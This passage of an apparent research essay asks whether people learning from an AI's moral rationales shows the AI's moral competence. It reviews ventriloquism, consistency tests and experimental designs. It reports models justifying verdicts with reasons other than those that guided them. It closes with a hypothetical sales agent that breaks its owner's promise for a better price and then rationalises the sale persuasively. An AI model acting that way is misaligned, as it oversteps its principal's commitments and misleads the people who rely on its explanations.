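| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

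In set 1, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Set 2 reverses all three judgments. The average of the two sets ranks the cases consistently in the order A, B, C. If the sets came from two learners, the pair would look consistent although neither learner was, so researchers need to score each learner separately.

Measuring a person's choice probabilities takes many questions, because they have to be estimated from repeated answers. Asking about each of the 21 pairs ten times would mean 210 judgments, and a learner who remembers earlier answers can repeat them. Learners may also have little room to improve, since Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral judgments were already transitive.

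A bad rule can easily pass a test of transitivity. Suppose a seller thinks it is worse to disappoint a parent than an uncle, and worse to disappoint an uncle than a stranger, whether or not anyone has agreed to anything. That ranking is transitive. Wasson and colleagues likewise treat transitivity in models as necessary but not sufficient for weighing values.

### After hearing the other side

Learners might judge their own progress if they have had time to think and have heard a good case against their new view. The participants in the two-week study had the time but never heard an opposing case.

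In the laptop case, researchers could wait two weeks, present the strongest argument for taking the $300, reveal that the AI had actually based its answer on the word "uncle", and ask whether the learner still accepts the point about promises. The counterargument would need to be as good as the original, which seems feasible because MoReBench's experts wrote opposing arguments that scored almost equally on the same rubrics. The rationale about greed might fail this test, because a learner who had accepted it would have to explain why selling a house to the highest bidder isn't greedy too.

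But people can keep a prejudice after hearing excellent arguments against it, or give up a sound principle because an opponent argues well, so it would help to know how fairly they weigh arguments. The Moral Competence Test, which researchers developed for people long before chatbots, is meant to measure this. Its "moral competence" is narrower than producing acceptable verdicts for the right reasons. As *Principle-based structured case discussions* describes the test, people give their opinion on each of two dilemmas, then rate six arguments for that opinion and six against it. They score well if they judge both sides by their own moral standards instead of just preferring the arguments that agree with them. For instance, a seller who cares about promises should give some weight to the argument that the extra $100 would let them keep a promise to their daughter.

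The test's arguments come from Kohlberg's stages of moral development. A learner who has come to like high-minded language after reading a lot of AI advice might score well by preferring arguments in that language on both sides.

### Reasonable or just fluent

Snoswell and colleagues would largely give up accuracy as the standard. They argue that people in a diverse society expect each other only to be reasonable, not to hold particular moral views, and that AI should meet the same standard. In their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Selling to the uncle or asking him whether he minds losing the laptop would pass, but pretending that it had broken would not.

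Where thoughtful people disagree, this is a better standard than a single correct verdict. But most sellers probably give acceptable verdicts before they read any rationale, so improvement would have to show up mainly in their reasons and consistency. Reasons are the easiest part to imitate, and Snoswell and colleagues want justifications that actually ground the verdict, not "appealing verbiage". They found that none of the 69 papers had tested for this. Nearly all the papers that evaluated reasoning quality relied on human assessment.

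The results from Kilov and colleagues give some reason to doubt such raters. In their second experiment, professional philosophers' answers did no better than ordinary people's on any of the five abilities. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday cases, or the raters, who were members of the public, may have been unable to recognize better reasoning. If so, they wouldn't recognize a learner's improvement either. On average, about 73% of them agreed on which answer was better, compared with a little over 60% if they had chosen at random. The researchers also acknowledge that differences in style between the models and the humans may have influenced the ratings.

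The Defining Issues Test, also designed for people, has a partial defense against empty fluency. It asks people to rate how important different considerations are to a decision. According to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, it includes some meaningless items to catch people who don't choose by meaning, for example because they want to fake a good score. A version for the laptop case might include "whether the sale instantiates the integrity of its own terms". Anyone who rates that as very important is probably responding to how it sounds.

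### A test that is hard to pass by imitation

Researchers can still score verdicts if they use only cases where people with different moral theories agree, and settle the answers before anyone reads the AI's rationale. They could then write several versions of each case, varying the morally relevant details. In the laptop case, the seller should turn down the $300 if the uncle or a stranger has already agreed to buy the laptop, but may take it if the uncle never agreed, or if he agreed and then told the seller to accept the better offer.

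| How the learner decides | Versions right, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Always turns down the better offer | 2 |
| Goes by whether the buyer is a relative | 1 |
| Goes by whether the story mentions an agreement | 3 |
| Goes by whether an agreement still binds | 4 |

Someone who has learned only to look for the word "agreed" would get 75% under average scoring, but zero if learners got credit only for getting a whole set right. Someone guessing has a one in 16 chance of getting one set right and a one in 4,096 chance of getting three sets right.

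The sets should cover different subjects, such as a bicycle, a flat and a babysitting job, with the important details buried among others. Learners should also give their reasons in one short sentence, so that the scorer can compare those reasons with their judgments. A learner who cites the promise but still holds the seller to it after the uncle has waived it is repeating a phrase.

A learner could pass all of this by memorizing "agreements bind unless waived." Each set therefore needs another version with a complication absent from the rationale, such as a seller who overstated the battery life before the uncle agreed. Two weeks later, the learners would hear a strong argument against what they had learned and then judge a new set.

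These results would need two comparison groups. One would see only the AI's verdicts, to show how much the reasons added. The other would read a rationale that is just as fluent but unsound, like the one about greed. If that group improved as much on the test as the people who read about promises, the test would be measuring something other than better moral judgment.

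## What successful teaching shows about the AI's moral competence

Suppose that in the test described above, people who read that a better offer does not cancel a promise judge the bicycle, the flat and the babysitting job better than people who saw only the verdict. Suppose they still do two weeks later. This improvement could occur even if promises don't guide the AI's verdicts in the way its rationale suggests. Most of the other possible explanations don't require a morally competent AI.

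### Where the improvement could come from

The AI may be competent. In that case, its verdict depends on whether an agreement still binds, it reports this in its rationale, and the learner learns the consideration that the AI relied on. If the uncle had released the seller, the AI would have given a different verdict and a different reason.

Alternatively, the AI may be good at writing moral arguments, a separate skill from reaching verdicts. People have written about promises for thousands of years, and a model trained on their writing can produce a sensible paragraph about this promise whatever triggered its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way. Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower on Kohlberg's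 scale than general-purpose models of comparable ability. That suggests the moral language comes from training on answers people approve of, but it is only one model.

The models' average stage barely changed between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and the study treats this as another warning sign. This evidence is less convincing, because two arguments can belong to the same stage and depend on completely different facts, and a person with settled principles might also score about the same on every dilemma.

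Good writing can make reasons look better than they are. In an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, people compared GPT-4's answers about why certain acts are wrong or acceptable with answers by university undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that experiment, argues that the AI's answers seemed superior because of their style. If so, people's admiration for the answers is weak evidence that the reasons in them are good, although a clear style could still help a learner take in a good reason.

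People could also learn from the verdicts alone, as medical trainees who saw labeled scans seem to have done. This would be better evidence of the AI's competence than learning from its rationales, because people who learn from an AI's verdicts pick up the rule it actually follows.

Finally, people may improve because they have spent an hour thinking about promises. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 15 small groups discussed the ethics of technology design with AI agents, partly through role-play. Nearly all participants became more aware of ethical issues, and their reasoning about consequences also improved, though by less. The study compared participants before and after the training, so it can't separate the AI's contributions from the effect of discussing the issues with other people.

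*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) included groups with and without an AI teammate, which debated whether a self-driving car should put its passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Comparing these groups can show what the AI adds to ordinary discussion. But the study looked at how people reasoned together about this one dilemma, so it doesn't show how well anyone could reason about a new case afterwards.

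### The facsimile problem

The worry about ventriloquism is a case of what Haas, May and colleagues call the "facsimile problem" in their February 2026 *Nature* paper on how to test models for moral competence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes the problem this way: nothing in the design of language models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. A model may be producing a copy of moral reasoning that reads exactly like the real thing.

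Someone who has just learned something from an AI is badly placed to judge its moral competence. People readily sense a mind behind fluent text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. A rationale that has improved the reader's judgment is likely to strengthen the impression of a mind.

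The UAB Reporter describes the tests that Haas, May and colleagues propose. Models have already absorbed the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so researchers need new questions that models can't answer by educated guessing. The paper's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that only matches patterns might treat such a case as if it were about incest.

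Researchers should also ask the same question in different words and formats. In one case the paper mentions, models reversed their answers to the same questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

The most useful proposal for the laptop case is to build questions with replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent AI should change its verdict on the laptop if the uncle releases the seller, but keep it if the uncle is replaced with a stranger.

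The researchers don't think a clever test can solve every difficulty. Because moral norms vary between cultures, the researchers suggest that the world may eventually need a joint effort to develop culture-specific tests. May told the UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, but that future ones might be.

Libert and colleagues put nine models through tests in this spirit. In one scenario, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five versions that differed only in wording and five levels of harm, from a contained leak to one that poisons a nature reserve and a nearby school, and ran each combination 100 times. Across this and two other scenarios, they checked four things:

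- whether the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes
- whether it moves in one direction, if at all, as the stakes rise
- whether repeated runs mostly agree
- whether the model avoids an option that everyone involved thinks is worse

No model did well on all three scenarios. At a single level of harm or risk, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points.

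An AI that reacted to the word "uncle" would probably fail the rewording test when the seller wrote "my mother's brother". An AI that went by kinship in general would pass that test but fail when the uncle told the seller to take the $300, because it would recommend a sale that neither of them wanted. Passing all four tests would not establish that the AI had the right reasons. Libert and colleagues describe the tests as a minimum that any coherent system must meet, whatever its values.

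A learner's score can only be indirect evidence about the AI, because it comes from the learner's answers, while all these tests use the AI's own.

### How far an improvement should change anyone's mind

A calculation with made-up probabilities shows how weak that evidence could be. Suppose someone thinks it is 50% likely that an AI has a competent verdict process. If it does, its rationales have a probability of 0.8 of improving learners' judgment. The figure isn't 1, because a competent AI may still explain itself badly. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.6, since the AI may write well anyway or the learners may improve for other reasons. Once the learners have improved, Bayes' rule gives:

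probability of competence = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

So a successful experiment has raised this person's confidence by only seven percentage points.

Now suppose an experiment could produce some more specific result, with a probability of 0.5 if the AI is competent and 0.1 if it isn't. If that result appears:

probability of competence = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 83%

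This specific result is much stronger evidence of moral competence than an ordinary improvement. It is five times as likely if the AI is competent as if it is not, whereas an ordinary improvement is only a third more likely. Even a competent AI would produce the specific result only half the time. If it does not appear, confidence in the AI's competence should fall to about 36%.

Repeating the ordinary teaching experiment may not help. Suppose that an AI without competence has a 75% chance of being a good moral writer, and that good writers succeed in 80% of experiments while poor ones never do. Its overall probability of success in one experiment is still 0.6 (0.75 × 0.8). One success rules out a poor writer. After that, a good writer without competence is as likely to succeed as a competent AI, so even ten successes in a row would leave confidence that the AI is competent at 57%.

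### Seven groups of learners

To get the more specific result, researchers would have to give people cases in which the possible rules lead to different verdicts. Each person might work through 20 sales in which the agreement, the family tie, the price and other details vary independently. Two weeks later, everyone would judge new cases without help, with the answers settled in advance. The groups would differ only in what they got with the 20 practice cases:

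- nothing, so that they practice alone
- the AI's verdict only
- the AI's rationale only, without the verdict
- the AI's verdict and its own rationale
- the AI's verdict and a rationale by another system that saw only the case and the verdict
- the opposite verdict and a rationale for it
- the AI's verdict and a rationale by a person

Separating a rationale from its verdict is hard. "A better offer doesn't cancel your agreement" reveals the verdict, while "Check whether you still have an agreement with anyone" leaves the learner something to work out, as the fact about milk does in the nutrition quiz.

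Each explanation predicts a different pattern. The table shows the expected gain over practice alone if that explanation were the whole story:

| What learners get | A competent process that the rationale conveys | Skill at moral writing | The verdicts | Practice and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | some | none | large | none |
| Rationale only | large | large | none | none |
| Verdict and own rationale | largest | large | large | none |
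| Verdict and another system's rationale | smaller than with its own | large | large | none |
| Opposite verdict and rationale | negative | negative | negative | none |
| Verdict and human rationale | depends on the writer's reasons | depends on the writer's skill | large | none |

Real results would probably mix these patterns. The group with the opposite verdict is especially useful for detecting the effect of reflection. If people improve after reading a good argument for the wrong answer, they must have improved by thinking about the argument rather than by accepting its conclusion.

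The result most like the one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 would be that people who saw only the verdicts got better at cases where agreement and kinship point in opposite directions, and that people who read the AI's own rationales improved more than those who read the other system's. An AI that went by kinship would be unlikely to produce this result, because its verdicts would teach people the wrong rule. But a competent AI could easily fail to produce it too, because learners might not spot the pattern in 20 verdicts, or the other system might think of the same reasons.

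That last possibility is a problem if the reasons are obvious. Suppose the uncle agreed to buy the laptop but later told the seller to take any better offer. The seller mentions this in a long message, along with the fact that the laptop gets too hot to touch. The AI advises against selling it to the new buyer. Another system asked to explain the verdict might cite the agreement, even though it no longer binds anyone. If the AI reached its verdict because of the heat, the learner could learn from its own rationale to look out for hidden dangers. A careful outsider would also notice the heat, but cases like this would at least give the AI's own rationale a chance to do better than an outsider's.

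The other system would have to write as well as the AI, or the comparison would again measure writing skill. Researchers could have an editor give all the rationales the same style and length, and could tell every learner the same thing about who wrote them. A second copy of the AI would write equally well, but it would be a poor choice of outsider because it would probably reach its verdicts by much the same process.

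The experiment would also need many people. By a standard rough calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of learners who pass takes about 385 people per group, or 2,700 in all. The advantage of an AI's own rationale could well be only five percentage points, and detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 people per group, or nearly 11,000 in all.

Researchers who care only about the AI's competence can test it with less work by looking at the AI's verdicts on the 20 sales. Verdicts that follow the agreement when it conflicts with the family tie are direct evidence of competence, and the learners' results add little to it. The seven groups would mainly show what makes the rationales effective for teaching.

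### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have compared these groups on moral cases and then tested people on new ones. Several studies include parts of this design. One of them, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), studied trust rather than learning. It altered AI reasoning about moral scenarios by leaving out steps or adding contradictions and invented facts, and varied how confident the reasoning sounded.

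| Study | What it compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Justification optional* | Opposite verdicts, each with and without an argument | Answers to the same dilemma |
| *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* | No advice, an AI's verdict, an AI's verdict with reasons, a human majority | Answers to the same dilemmas |
| Tamura and colleagues | Younger and older adults, each given arguments against their own answers | Reversals on the same dilemmas |
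| Mayne and colleagues | A model's own explanation and another model's | How well AI observers predicted the model |
| *Critical or Compliant?* | Intact and altered reasoning | Trust |

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* shares the most groups with the proposed experiment. Its 165 participants answered dilemmas alone, after hearing four actors give the same answer, or after hearing what they believed was an AI but was actually a hidden person playing recorded messages in a robotic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors and the "AI" gave answers that most people would reject. Reasons only a sentence or two long made participants much more willing to follow the "AI" (Cohen's d of 0.80).

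No AI reached the verdicts in this experiment, and the answers were deliberately bad, yet the reasons still seem to have persuaded people. There is some doubt about this result because of how the paper describes its conformity index. It says the index measures how far people were from answers derived from the control group, with a shorter distance counting as more conformity, but the "AI" was supposed to disagree with the control group.

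The chatbot that Teng and colleagues used also argued in either direction, depending only on a person's first rating. The aim given in its instructions was to make the rating "more justified and more reflective", but the direction was random when the first rating was exactly 5. Such a chatbot can supply relevant considerations, but its success is no evidence of whether those considerations would guide its own verdict.

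Mayne and colleagues come closest to comparing an AI's own rationale with an outsider's. In all five model families, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its answers better than an outsider's did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The Gemma 3 models showed this advantage even though they don't reason privately before answering, so access to hidden reasoning can't be its only source. This is evidence that explanations carry some information from inside the model. But an explanation could also help observers predict a model's answers by revealing a prejudice. On moral dilemmas, even a model's own explanations helped the observers only a little.

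### Whether explaining well is a kind of competence

The discussion so far has treated skill at moral writing as an alternative to moral competence. Some researchers would reply that finding good reasons is part of being morally competent. Kilov and colleagues scored five abilities, including identifying the relevant features of a case and saying why they matter, and a good rationale needs both of these. Someone who points out that a price agreed over dinner is a promise has noticed something morally important, whatever they would have done in the seller's place.

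A related view is that a justification should be judged by whether it survives scrutiny. People rarely have an answer key for a hard moral decision, so they ask whoever made it to give reasons and answer objections. In a test based on this practice, Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas and accepted any verdict. Another model then identified the main type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the critical questions that go with it. If the AI appealed to the rule that agreements are binding, it might have to say whether the uncle has released the seller and whether a more important rule conflicts with it. Two AI judges scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and strong enough to support the conclusion.

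The models did well, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 18% of the scored defenses failed at least one criterion, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two thirds of these failures. Weak defenses typically hedged the original claim instead of contradicting it. One strong version of the facsimile hypothesis holds that an imitation of moral reasoning collapses when someone questions its steps. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that this version is false for these dilemmas.

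But a good imitation would probably answer the questions well too. The human writing that models learn from is full of objections and replies, so an AI that is merely skilled at moral writing can handle both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a morally competent AI would answer the questions well with a probability of 0.95, and a merely skilled writer with a probability of 0.85. Someone who was 50% confident that the AI was competent should be 53% confident after it answers well.

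The test also showed that a model can reason with one argument and then defend its verdict with another. For eight of the nine models, the researchers could compare the reasoning before the verdict, or a summary of it, with the justification afterwards. Each of these models switched to a different type of argument on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications, similar to the shift towards consequentialist reasons that Samway and colleagues found. The models also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their later justifications, though they could see both texts, which may have helped.

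On the opposing view, reasons have to guide an AI's verdicts, not just accompany them. May told the UAB Reporter that an AI is not competent if it produces predictions without responding to the relevant reasons. Zhu and Lazar write that a safe AI must be able to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons, and constrain its behavior accordingly. Snoswell and colleagues also want justifications that ground the verdict. Freire and colleagues discuss an even stronger sense of moral competence that involves motivation, responsibility and concern, and no skill at argument would satisfy it.

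The strongest reason for this view is that defending verdicts and reaching them consistently are separate abilities. Henselmans and colleagues point out that the models that defended their verdicts well failed Libert and colleagues' consistency tests. An AI could advise a seller to keep an agreement, give the opposite advice when the seller rephrases the question, and defend both answers well.

The two sides may be talking about different outputs, the verdict and the rationale. If moral competence means producing acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them right, an AI could be competent at explaining moral cases without being competent at deciding them. Suppose researchers delete the agreement from the laptop case. An AI that still writes about keeping promises is reciting a stock phrase. An AI that stops mentioning the promise, and brings up the danger when the message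 mentions the heat, is responding to the right features when it explains, even if "uncle" still decides its verdict.

Humans show a similar combination, though some people will find the AI's too odd to count as competence. A person may see exactly why a promise matters when advising a friend, then break one when their own money is at stake. We would say that this person knows how to think about promises but can't be trusted to keep them.

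Successful teaching is mainly evidence that the AI can explain well, and only if the cases vary. An AI that cited a promise in every answer would teach people to look for promises. It would seem like an excellent teacher until someone asked it about a case without one, such as a sale in which nobody promised anything.

### What a user could rely on

The label matters less than what the AI is for, because different uses depend on different abilities.

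| What the user does | What has to be true of the AI |
|---|---|
| Asks for considerations to weigh before deciding | It usually finds the ones that matter |
| Asks for objections to a decision already made | It can argue well for the other side |
| Follows its verdicts without reading the reasons | Its verdicts are usually right, including in unfamiliar cases |
| Uses its reasons to predict its later verdicts | Its rationales are largely faithful |
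| Lets it make decisions alone | The right considerations guide its verdicts, however someone words the case |

An AI that explains well is enough for someone who asks for considerations or objections, as long as they can judge what it offers. An explanation that survives questioning is more useful to them than one that doesn't, since the questions may expose a false premise or a contradiction. For the other uses, neither a good explanation nor a record of successful teaching is enough.

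Suppose the seller goes on holiday and leaves an AI agent in charge of their online sales. They had earlier watched it turn down $300 for the laptop because a better offer does not cancel a promise, and they found the reason so convincing that they now keep agreements they would once have broken. The seller has promised a bicycle to a stranger, but while they are away, the agent accepts a higher offer for it. When the seller complains, the agent explains that the stranger had paid no deposit and could easily find another bicycle, and it has a reasonable answer to every objection. The seller knows that the sale was wrong, partly because of what the agent taught them about the laptop.
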